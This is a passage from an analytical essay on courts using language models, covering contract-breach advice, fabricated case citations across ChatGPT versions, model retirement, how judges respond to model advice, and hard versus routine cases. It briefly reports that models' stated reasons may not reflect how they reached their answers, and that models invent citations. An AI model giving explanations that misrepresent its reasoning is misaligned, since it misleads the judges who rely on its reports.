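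In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five models for advice in cases like this and collected 158,388 decisions. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Gemini Pro's rate was 71.3%, according to Rizner's summary of the paper, published by Vanderbilt's law school. All the models correctly calculated the point at which breach would become profitable, about $2,001, so arithmetic errors don't explain the gap. Rizner suggests that the models may have different "normative guardrails". That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the models' safety training, so it can't identify the cause.

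Instructions also changed the advice, in ways that would be hard to predict. When told to act as the client's attorney, Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often. GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time with or without the instruction. A court that switched models but kept its tested prompt could therefore find that the prompt now had the opposite effect.

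As with repeated runs of one case, we can learn little about other kinds of dispute from the huge number of decisions. Advising one party is also different from ruling on a case, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 might both order Garside to pay Pell the same damages if asked to decide the case afterwards. The experiment also compares rival companies' models, which probably differ more than successive versions of one company's model do. But it does show that two capable models can agree on the figures and still give opposite advice, so a court that tested only a new version's legal arithmetic wouldn't find out whether it treated promises differently.

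### Fabricated citations across eight versions

Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked them in two legal databases and counted a citation as fabricated if the case didn't exist or the reference led to a case with a different name.

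The rate fell from around 25% in the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise (*p* = 0.001). If each citation in a draft has the same independent probability *r* of being fabricated, the probability that a draft with *n* citations contains at least one fabrication is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Among drafts with ten citations, 12% would contain at least one fabrication at the GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. Fabrications probably cluster in difficult drafts, so the real shares would be lower. But newer models put more citations in each document, and since GPT-4o they have cited lesser-known cases, which take longer to check.

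Liu and colleagues built the prompts by working backwards from real court filings that contained fabricated citations, so the rates may be higher than for ordinary legal drafting. The rates also describe what people got without paying. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the researchers' own summary, limits its conclusion to free or low-cost models. A company may give free users a cheaper model than its best one, so the free product can get worse at citations while the company's best model improves.

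### Old successes and old failures

A good result for one model version doesn't show that the next will do as well. A ministry that tested the mid-2024 GPT-4o on citations, then accepted each update as an improvement, would have ended up with about five times as many fabricated citations.

Better models had overtaken GPT-5.1 by December 2026, so it would also be wrong to conclude from its results that language models necessarily make up law and can't be trusted to cite it. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested whether newer models could cite Thai statutes from memory, and checked whether each section they cited existed. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Two of the Gemini 4 models invented three of 3,995 and four of 4,489. This task is easier than citing cases, because a wrong section number still counts as genuine if that section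 exists. Some new models still invent law often. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1%.

Judgments of guilt show a similar change. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave a GPT-4o release from May 2024 and a GPT-5.2 release from December 2025 the same six simplified criminal cases and asked for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. When the incriminating evidence came last instead of first, the average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.77 for GPT-4o and from 4.79 to 5.02 for GPT-5.2. When the models also had to give a rating halfway through, the order of the evidence made a difference of 1.8 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for GPT-5.2. Citing the GPT-4o figures against a court using GPT-5.2 would exaggerate the order effect, although the newer model still showed one.

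In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4's answers to identical questions differed markedly between its March and June versions. *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, a test by the law firm Linklaters, recorded a best score of 4.4 out of 10 in October 2023 and 6.4 in the next round. These results are now dated and mostly useful as a warning against treating any score as permanent.

Old experiments still have some value, because a mistake shared by several model versions from different companies is a reason to check the next version for it. Katz and Zamir found formalism in three companies' models, so it is worth testing for in any model a court considers. The court can't tell from the earlier results whether a new model is also formalist unless someone runs that model.

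### Models that researchers can no longer run

The simplest way to find out whether an old result still holds is to run the experiment again on both the old model and the new one. For many of the main experiments, this is already impossible or soon will be. In July 2026, Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, reported how four models had forecast every case argued on its merits in the US Supreme Court's latest term. By the end of November, Anthropic had retired one of the four. The dates below come from the lists that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own services, including an earlier edition, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, for the oldest GPT-4o release:

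| Model | Experiments that used it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | War crimes appeal; rules against justice | May 2024 release due to shut down on 23 October 2026; the others on 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5 | Car accident case; contract breach; Supreme Court forecasts | Shuts down on 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | Persuadability | Shuts down on 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | Order of evidence | No shutdown date announced |
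| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rules against justice; Polish examination | Retired on 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Contract breach | Retired on 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Persuadability; Supreme Court forecasts | Retired on 30 November 2026 |

A researcher can sometimes find a retired model elsewhere, because companies that resell access set their own retirement dates. An automated answer on Microsoft Learn (2026) gave 5 February 2027 as the date for GPT-5 on Microsoft's service. Resellers can also move customers to a different model themselves. According to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o installations from 9 March 2026. If a court had such an installation, a different model could have started deciding its claims without the court doing anything.

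Companies retire models mainly because running them is expensive. Anthropic says the cost of keeping old models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3 and has promised to preserve its models' weights long term. It acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models for comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until then, someone who wants to check the contract study can't use the preserved weights.

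### What a study needs to record

Because the model may become unavailable, a study has to record enough for others to examine the result without it: the exact version, the dates of the runs, every setting, the full prompts (including instructions that set the model's role) and all the outputs. Bessis and colleagues come close. They name both dated releases, give the temperature and the number of trials, print the instructions and explain that each trial started afresh. By contrast, the abstract of *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* mentions only GPT, Gemini and Claude, and the abstract of Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* mentions only GPT-4o. A judge who read only the abstracts couldn't tell whether the system she was using was the one they tested.

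Saved outputs let another researcher recount the errors, apply a different definition of error or look for new patterns. They can't show what the model would have done with a different question. If someone suspects that GPT-4o ignored sympathy in the war crimes appeal because of one sentence in the packet, they have to run the model without that sentence to test the idea, and soon nobody will be able to do that through OpenAI.

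Full outputs also help when published figures conflict. Liu and colleagues' summary reports that GPT-5 with search tools caught 18.2% of incorrect page references, but their paper reports 52.8%. The paper describes corrections to the answer key, which may explain part of the difference, and the researchers may also have changed the software around the model. A reader with the outputs of both runs could find out what caused the difference.

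Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that much of the work supporting the use of models to interpret legal texts fails at this basic level. They report that small changes to a model, its settings or its input can change the outcome of a case. They compare such experiments to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. Good records let others see which choices of model, settings and input a result depended on, though they don't make the result less fragile.

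### What a court needs at each update

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. OpenAI gives three months for specialised variants, may give only two weeks for preview models, and reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons. Both companies advise customers to test the replacement on their own work before switching, but leave them to decide what counts as passing.

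A court therefore needs a dated release with fixed instructions, tools and settings, and a contract that forbids unannounced upgrades. It also needs a private set of test cases. The 200 closed claims would work if the court replaces some each year as the law changes. Before anyone sees the results, the court needs a written rule for what triggers a retest and what the new version must achieve. A new prompt or search tool should trigger a retest, as new weights do.

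The overall score is a poor basis for that rule. Suppose the old version matched the court in 180 of the 200 claims and the new one matches it in 184. If each claim has two possible outcomes, between 4 and 36 rulings could change. With 36 changes, the new version corrects all 20 of the old version's mismatches and introduces 16 new ones, so nearly one claimant in five gets a different result while the score rises by two percentage points. A split of 20 to 16 is also weak evidence of improvement. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, a split at least that uneven would occur about 62% of the time.

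A new version can do worse on claims like Pell's even if its total score stays the same. It could match the court in all 160 claims that depended on documents, up from 156, but in only 20 of the 40 that depended on what somebody had said, down from 24. Its total would still be 180, but its rate of agreement with the court in claims like Pell's would have dropped from 60% to 50%. So the rule should set a minimum score for each important type of claim, and judges should review every ruling that changes, without knowing which version gave which answer.

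The timetable can make this difficult. When OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement in June 2026, it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. Its current list recommends GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A court that spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide in the autumn whether to start again with GPT-6.1 Sol. If the new version fails the test and the old one is about to be retired, the claims have to go back to judges, so the court has to maintain its capacity to hear them.

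A court could avoid the deadline by downloading a model, or perhaps by paying for private access to a retired one, which OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange. But neither model would be updated when the law changes. If Parliament changed the rule on fitness for purpose, somebody would have to add the new rule to the prompt or the search collection and check that the model applies it instead of the one it learned in training.

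### Like cases before and after an update

Suppose the old version rejects Pell's claim on a Friday. On Monday, the new version allows another buyer's identical claim, which also rests on the same sort of text message and an unrecorded telephone call. Since the law and the evidence are the same, the only honest explanation Pell could be given for losing is that a company released new software over the weekend.

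Courts sometimes treat like cases differently over time. A higher court may overrule a precedent, and people who lost under the old rule usually can't reopen their cases. But the higher court gives a reason, which lawyers can criticise and later courts can limit. When Parliament changes a rule, it can specify a starting date. A model update comes with no legal reason for the new result. The new version can write a persuasive judgment for the second buyer, but it won't explain why the same facts led to the opposite result on Friday.

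Nobody retests a retired judge's successor on 200 old claims, but the case for retesting an updated model is stronger. A new judge changes the results only in the cases she hears, while other judges carry on as before and an appeal court can settle their disagreements. A model update replaces the decision-maker in every case at once, leaving no earlier version in use that could produce a different result.

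The court could keep the old version for every claim filed before a certain date. This would treat Pell and others who filed at the same time equally, but if the new version is better, the court would knowingly give them worse decisions. It could instead run both versions for a while and send a claim to a judge whenever they disagree. That is fairer to the people in the queue and would show which types of claim the update affects. In the example with 36 changed rulings, judges would have to hear 18% of the claims. Neither arrangement helps those who lost earlier unless the court reopens their cases.

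If Pell appeals after the old version is no longer available, nobody can rerun it to see whether the order of the evidence affected her result. The appeal judge would have only the saved prompt, the output and whatever reasons the model wrote, so would probably have to decide the claim afresh.

Rizner suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI-assisted decisions consider naming a "model of record" when they sign a contract. This would stop either side from shopping for a favourable model after a disagreement. It would work better for a bookcase due in six weeks than for a ten-year supply agreement, where the named model will almost certainly be unavailable by the time anyone needs it. Parties to a long contract would have to name a model that they can both download and keep, or agree on how to choose its successor.

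## The accuracy of a model alone and the decisions of judges it advises

A court that has chosen one version of a model may still have a judge decide claims like Ruth Pell's and use the model only for advice. How often the judge is right depends on the model's standalone accuracy and on what she does when she disagrees with it.

### When the judge and the model disagree

Suppose each claim has two possible outcomes, one of them correct. The judge alone is right in 80% of claims and the model alone in 90%. If their errors are independent, the claims divide like this:

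| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 72% | 8% |
| Judge wrong | 18% | 2% |

When the two agree, the judge has no reason to change her mind. They disagree in 26% of claims. Let *r* be the probability that she adopts the model's differing answer when the model is right, and *w* the probability that she adopts it when the model is wrong. Then:

joint accuracy = 0.72 + 0.18*r* + 0.08(1 − *w*)

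| How the judge responds to disagreement | *r* | *w* | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes her mind | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Gives way half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85% |
| Always gives way | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Usually recognises good advice | 0.9 | 0.3 | about 94% |
| Resists good advice and accepts bad | 0.3 | 0.8 | 79% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but in the last row the judge does slightly worse than she would without it. A judge who defers to the model equally often whether it is right or wrong will have an accuracy between her unaided accuracy and the model's. To do better than the model, she has to tell its good advice from its bad.

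The result in the last row could occur if the model's correct answers tend to be surprising and its errors tend to sound familiar. A judge might reject a sound but unusual argument for Pell, and then stop believing an honest buyer after reading a well-written paragraph about buyers who exaggerate.

The formula's assumption that errors are independent is also optimistic. A model that learned law from judges' writing may get the same claims wrong as the judge. In the extreme case, she is also wrong on every claim the model gets wrong. They are then both right in 80% of claims and both wrong in 10%. The model can correct her only in the remaining 10%, so she can't get above 90% however well she uses its advice.

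### Risk scores at bail hearings

Most of the evidence on how judges respond to algorithmic advice comes from studies of older software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, calculates scores from a person's age and criminal record. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula turned the scores into a recommendation either to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. Researchers randomly chose the hearings at which the judge saw the recommendation.

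*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) found, on preliminary data, that an algorithm's recommendations had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that the recommendations prevented some unnecessarily harsh decisions about women and led to stricter ones about men with high scores.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) asked whether the decisions became more accurate. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without that condition (the selective labels problem). Random assignment of recommendations to hearings offers a way around this, because the hearings with and without a recommendation should contain the same share of people who would offend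 if released on a signature.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people. With the recommendation, the judge requires bail from 20 more people, and five fewer of those released on a signature go on to offend. By this standard, five of the 20 extra bail decisions are justified and 15 are not, so the judge makes ten more errors overall. This gives the difference in errors between the groups, although the total in each remains unknown.

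In the trial, the recommendations did not change the judge's error rate. Following them automatically would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, mainly because they called for cash bail too often. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried a language model as a replacement, and it also did worse than the judge.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the hearings at which the judge saw it and in 69.9% of those at which the judge did not. Disagreement was therefore 24.5% instead of about 30%, so seeing the recommendation seems to have removed only about a fifth of the disagreements. A court that reports how often its judges agree with a model reveals very little about how much the model influences them.

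In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override the scores. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. The influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges were using scores as a shortcut.

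Some judges override much better than others. The review describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, a minority of whom outperformed the software. These judges seemed to make better use of information the software lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, although an address predicted little about misconduct. A court that calculates one average *r* and *w* for all its judges would miss these differences.

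The design of a trial may also affect how judges respond. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a judge responds more to recommendations as more of her cases come with one. If real judges behave this way, a trial that provides advice in half the cases will understate the effect of providing it in all of them.

### A number and a page of reasons

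A risk score of four out of six covers only one narrow question, and the judge still has to decide what to do about it and explain why. A language model can write a full judgment, with both the decision and the reasons, that she could sign with few changes. Disregarding that judgment takes more effort than disregarding a score, because she has to work out what is wrong with the reasons.

Language models also explain themselves fluently, which makes their advice seem more credible than older automated advice, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The same paper reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking it. People are especially likely to skip the check when they have much else to think about, as a judge with many hearings does. So the finding that judges did not over-rely on risk scores gives little reassurance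 that they won't over-rely on language models.

A reader can check written reasons, which is an advantage over a score, but how much this helps depends on what the reasons contain. A statement that Pell "probably did not mention the records" gives the judge nothing to verify. But if the reasons quote the text message and give its location in the file, she can read the message and see whether it supports the conclusion.

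### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built and tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which are rulings for the claimant when the defendant has not responded. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff up to 30,000 such requests in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The assistant, which runs on GPT-4.1, reports whether the file meets each of seven legal requirements and highlights the passages it relied on.

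Its design draws on earlier experiments that Worledge and colleagues review. When models explained their reasoning freely, people became more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Explanations that helped people check the evidence could reduce this over-reliance. Other work had shown that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, which is another reason to quote the file.

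After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 real cases each. Chance decided which students had the assistant. The researchers scored every answer against the majority view of three trained research assistants. The table shows accuracy on five requirements and leaves out two that every case met:

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
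| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across all seven requirements, the assistant raised students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by about 26%. Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, which would mean they were correcting some of its errors, but the margins were small and not statistically significant.

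The students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they accepted some in cases that students without it had reviewed correctly, which is over-reliance. A court wants selective reliance, meaning a high *r* with a low *w*. The students were selective enough to gain more from good advice than they lost from bad.

The last row of the table shows why overall accuracy can be misleading. Accuracy rose by only about one point, but students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 requests that asked for more than the complaint allowed, while students without it caught 11. The assisted students also wrongly rejected a few more valid requests, which offset most of the gain. An inflated judgment would matter much more to a debtor than having to refile would matter to a claimant.

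The results are encouraging for this kind of work, where finding the answer takes longer than checking it. The date of the last payment may be anywhere in a file of about 55 pages, but once the assistant highlights it, anyone can read it. With Pell's telephone call, by contrast, the assistant could quote her statement and Tom Garside's, but the judge would still have to decide which to believe.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

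The trial of JudgeGPT by Mehmood and colleagues was much larger and took place in working courts. It involved 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, in 118 district courts. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. For each question, it searches 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the prompt, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

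The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One received JudgeGPT and targeted training, which consisted of six 90-minute online lectures on using the tool for judicial work and checking its answers. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group took the general course without getting the tool. The last two columns show average use compared with the control group's zero, after statistical adjustment:

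| Group | Judges | Logins | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | 0 | 0 |

Access without targeted training therefore led to little use. In a later survey, 55% of the control group said they frequently used generative AI of any kind. The share was 13 points higher among judges with targeted training. It was also higher among judges with access and the general course, but that smaller difference could have been due to chance.

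Use also declined over time. In March 2025, 692 of the 1,326 registered users logged in at least once, compared with 234 of 1,531 in May 2026. Some users may have moved to newer systems.

In nearly 60% of the logged prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted JudgeGPT to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, either asking what the decision should be or requesting reasons or a whole judgment with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge, for example, asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where invented law is harder to spot.

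Mehmood and colleagues also estimate that courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year in a district with median exposure, where about 20% of judges had JudgeGPT and targeted training. That is 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

This estimate compares districts by the share of their judges in the first wave, the 487 who began targeted training in March 2024. The researchers did not compare the three groups directly because court records give totals by district, not by judge, and the latest available records ended in 2024, before the control group started its course in February 2025. Individual judges were randomly assigned to the groups, rather than whole districts to high or low exposure.

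The estimate also implies a very large effect per judge. An average district has about 20 judges, so 20% exposure means about four, and each would have to account for roughly 450 extra cases a year. Judges reported deciding about 120 cases a month before the trial, so this would be an increase of about 30%. The trained judges opened the tool only some 60 times in 40 weeks. They could also have applied what they learned to other AI tools, but an increase of that size is still a lot to expect.

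The estimate also calls for caution because the researchers had to separate a 6% effect from a much larger national rise in closed cases. Courts nationwide closed about 3.3 million cases in 2023 and 5 million in 2024, an increase far too large for the trial to explain. The summary statistics also list the share of trained judges in a district with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but a share can't exceed 1, so either the table or the underlying variable contains a mistake. It is plausible that JudgeGPT helped courts resolve more cases, but the size of the effect needs confirming with later records.

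Appeals fell slightly, by less than 1% of the average rate of 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The decline was marginally significant, and it was no longer significant after the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. But there was no sign that faster work led to more appeals.

To assess the writing, the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare judgments each judge wrote before and after the training. It chose the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers, who didn't know which judgments were later, agreed with its choices 71% of the time and with each other 73%. The difference between the groups is statistically weak, and the judges had submitted the judgments themselves as part of the course.

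None of these measures shows whether individual rulings were right. If a judge wrongly disbelieves a tenant and writes a clear judgment against them, that judgment still adds one to the district total, and its text may score well. The tenant may never appeal. The researchers also don't yet know how often higher courts reverse the judgments, because appeals take years.

The trial data cannot provide *r* and *w* either, because nobody recorded what the judges thought before they consulted JudgeGPT, and the researchers classified the judges' prompts without looking at the replies. The researchers could still learn something about accuracy by drawing judgments at random from each group and having experienced judges review the full records without knowing which judges had the tool. This would take far more work than counting cases, but it would test whether the extra rulings were good.

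### Independent reading and the design of the screen

The joint-accuracy formula assumes that the judge reaches her own answer before she sees the model's. If she reads the recommendation first, she may never form one. She could also repeat the model's mistakes if she reads its summary instead of the file. If the summary leaves out a text message that helps Pell, the judge and the model may both rule for Garside, with no disagreement to prompt a second look.

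To include this loss of independent reading in the example, suppose the model's summary misleads the judge in half of the 8% of claims where the model is wrong and she would have been right. Their joint accuracy then falls from about 94% to 91%, even if she usually recognises good advice (*r* = 0.9, *w* = 0.3).

In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that the ordinary chat window makes such problems worse because it shows a single answer and hides the fact that another run might have produced a different one. A single answer can also act as an anchor, pulling the reader's judgment towards it even if it is arbitrary. The paper cites a laboratory sentencing experiment by Spamann and colleagues, in which an arbitrary number influenced judges and students at least as much as precedent did.

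They propose that the software show several answers side by side, mark where these overlap or differ, and save the prompts and outputs. They think such a display would have shown sooner that the results in the American trampoline case were fragile. It would help less against a consistent error, because Pell's judge might take the repeated answer as confirmation.

For long documents, Nielsen and colleagues suggest highlighting important passages in the full text, so that readers can still see the surrounding text. A 2024 study of 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues describe, provides some experimental support. Highlighting reduced the time students spent on legal complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

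Another safeguard is to have the judge record a preliminary view before she sees any output, as Schlegel proposes for drafting tools. This protects her independent reading, but how she then uses the model also matters. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome and then told a language model to justify it. A model used this way always supports the judge's decision, so it can't correct her. Her accuracy stays at 80%, though her judgments may become more persuasive, and she may overlook errors in reasons that support her decision.

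The software could avoid both problems by having the judge and the model each answer before seeing the other's answer. If they disagreed, the software would show the judge the strongest passages in the file for each side. This takes longer than accepting a draft, so a court that adopted the model to save time might be tempted to drop the procedure.

### A human in the loop and a weak model

People sometimes defend a doubtful model by pointing out that there is a "human in the loop", meaning someone who reviews its output before it takes effect. On this view, the model's accuracy matters less because the judge will catch its mistakes. If the judge is right 80% of the time and the model's accuracy is *m*, the formula becomes:

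joint accuracy = 0.8*m* + 0.2*mr* + 0.8(1 − *m*)(1 − *w*)

In the test of 200 closed claims, the model matched the court in 90% overall but in only 60% of the claims that, like Pell's, depended on what somebody had said. If we treat the court's rulings as correct, a judge's joint accuracy would be as follows:

| How the judge responds | 90% model | 60% model |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes her mind | 80% | 80% |
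| Gives way half the time | 85% | 70% |
| Always gives way | 90% | 60% |
| Usually recognises good advice (*r* = 0.9, *w* = 0.3) | 94% | 81% |

With the 60% model, even a judge who is very good at recognising sound advice gains only about one point. To break even, she has to adopt correct advice about 2.7 times as often as incorrect advice. A judge who defers to the model half the time loses ten points and may not realise it, because the court has told her the model is 90% accurate. It would be better to switch off the recommendations for claims like Pell's.

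In the Dane County trial, the recommendations were less accurate than the judge. The judge seldom changed a decision because of them, so they did no detectable harm or good. A court gains nothing from advice that its judges are right to ignore, even if ignoring it prevents harm.

Reviewers also need enough time. In Los Angeles, humans review requests for default judgment without a model. Worledge and colleagues looked at a random sample of 92 requests and found that the court had granted all of them, including six with defects that should have led it to refuse. Even a careful attorney will miss things with four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements. If a ministry introduced a model and then shortened the time for each small claim, judges would review the model's output under similar pressure.

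Warnings alone are unlikely to solve this. According to *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires people who operate high-risk systems to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. But a warning might make a judge more suspicious of good advice as well as bad. If it lowered *r* from 0.9 to 0.6 and *w* from 0.3 to 0.2, her accuracy with the 90% model would fall from about 94% to 89%.

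A court could measure *r* and *w* before relying on its judges to catch a model's mistakes. Judges would decide closed claims, record their answers, read the model's recommendation and decide again. The court should include the model's real errors at the rate they normally occur, since judges may be more alert if they expect many mistakes. It should also report the results separately for each type of claim.

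The test would have to be fairly large. With 200 claims and the accuracies in the main example, one judge would see only about 16 where she was right and the model was wrong. If she deferred to the model in 30% of those, the margin of error would be more than 20 percentage points either way. Several judges would have to decide the same claims, preferably with no more time than they have on an ordinary working day.

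## From routine cases to hard ones

Reporting results separately for each type of claim matters most when some claims are much harder than others. A model may do very well on the routine claims that make up most of a court's caseload and badly on the few that competent lawyers disagree about. If nearly all the test cases are routine, its overall score will barely reflect its poor performance on the hard ones.

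### What makes a case hard

Ruth Pell's claim is hard mainly because the facts are in dispute, since only she and Tom Garside heard the telephone call. The rule's wording could also make it hard, because "reasonably fit" doesn't settle whether a one-centimetre sag is a defect. Two appeal rulings might conflict, with one accepting a spoken remark as enough to make a purpose known and the other requiring something in writing. The situation might be new, for instance if Pell had mentioned the records only to a chatbot that took Garside's orders. Or a clear rule might produce an unfair result, as when the deadline for complaints passes while the buyer is in hospital.

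In a 1958 essay, Hart illustrated open wording with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car falls within the core of the word "vehicle", where its meaning is settled, but a bicycle or a toy car falls within the penumbra, where the word alone doesn't show whether the rule applies. Hart thought that judges must use discretion in such cases, guided by aims such as the purpose of the rule, because existing law doesn't determine the result.

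The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that hard cases still have right answers. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a man murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but New York's highest court ruled against him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are part of the law, so the judges were applying law rather than inventing it. In *Hard Cases* (1975) he imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman ability who could work out which decision best fits and justifies the whole body of existing law. Dworkin held that the party favoured by that decision has a right to win, even if real lawyers never agree on which decision it is.

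The dispute between Hart and Dworkin affects what an accuracy figure means. If Hart is right, a model that is "60% accurate" in the penumbra has matched the choices of particular judges 60% of the time, because the law had no answer to match. The figure could measure accuracy about the law if Dworkin is right, but researchers would need an answer key written by Hercules, his ideal judge. Neither theory helps with the telephone call, which raises a question of fact.

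*Riggs* was hard even though the statute's wording was clear. Anyone who sorted cases by looking for vague words would have classed it as routine.

### How the mix of cases sets the score

Let *h* be the share of hard cases, *a* the model's accuracy on routine cases and *b* its accuracy on hard ones. Then:

overall accuracy = (1 − *h*)*a* + *hb*

If 5% of cases are hard, and a model is right in 99% of routine cases and 60% of hard ones, its overall accuracy is about 97% (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60). In 1,000 claims, it makes about 10 errors among the 950 routine ones and 20 among the 50 hard ones. About two thirds of the errors fall on the 5% of claimants whose cases are hard.

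In a court where 30% of cases are hard, the same model scores 87%. The mix of cases can also change which model scores higher. Suppose a second model is right in 97% of routine cases and 80% of hard ones. It scores slightly lower than the first model in the first court (96% to 97%) but higher in the second (92% to 87%). The two models score the same when about 9% of cases are hard.

A test that copies the court's usual mix will contain few hard cases. About ten of 200 claims would be hard, and if the model got six of those right, its true accuracy on hard claims could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Researchers can get a better estimate by including more hard cases. They can then report accuracy on routine and hard cases separately and use the formula to calculate the overall score for a particular court.

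### Which disputes reach a court

The share of hard cases depends on how disputes get into the sample. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that clear disputes tend to settle because both sides can see who would win. Leaving aside the cost of negotiating, the parties go to trial only if:

(*P*₁ − *P*₂)*J* > *C*₁ + *C*₂

*P*₁ is the claimant's estimate of her chance of winning, *P*₂ is the defendant's estimate of that chance, *J* is the sum at stake, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are what a trial would cost each side. Suppose £1,400 is at stake and a hearing would cost Pell and Garside £140 each. Their estimates have to differ by more than 20 percentage points before a hearing makes sense.

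If Pell had a signed order form that mentioned the records, they might both put her chance of winning at 95%. She would accept anything above £1,190 and he would pay up to £1,470, so they would settle. If she had only the telephone call, she might put her chance at 75% and he might put it at 25%. She would want at least £910 and he would pay no more than £490, so they would go to court. Such large disagreements are most likely when a case is close, so hard cases make up a larger share of contested trials than of disputes in general.

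The theory assumes that both sides take part, but many defendants in debt cases don't. A court's caseload can therefore include many unopposed claims and a smaller number of disputes that both sides thought they could win.

Publication also affects which cases are available for testing, because courts are more likely to publish rulings that develop the law than rulings on routine disputes. A test built from published opinions therefore probably contains too many hard legal questions to represent a small-claims list, and it may make a model look worse than it would be on routine claims. A test built from undefended debt claims contains too few hard questions and may make a model look better than it would be on contested claims.

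The mix of cases could also change after a court adopts a model. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, a February 2026 interview, Bridget McCormack argued that the law should be more deterministic in most cases, and that people would then have fewer disputes. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, headed the American Arbitration Association at the time. By Priest and Klein's reasoning, the disputes that disappeared would mostly be routine. If 800 of the 950 routine claims settled without a hearing, the court would have 150 routine claims and 50 hard ones left. The model's score would fall from 97% to 89%, although its accuracy on each type of claim would not have changed.

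### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

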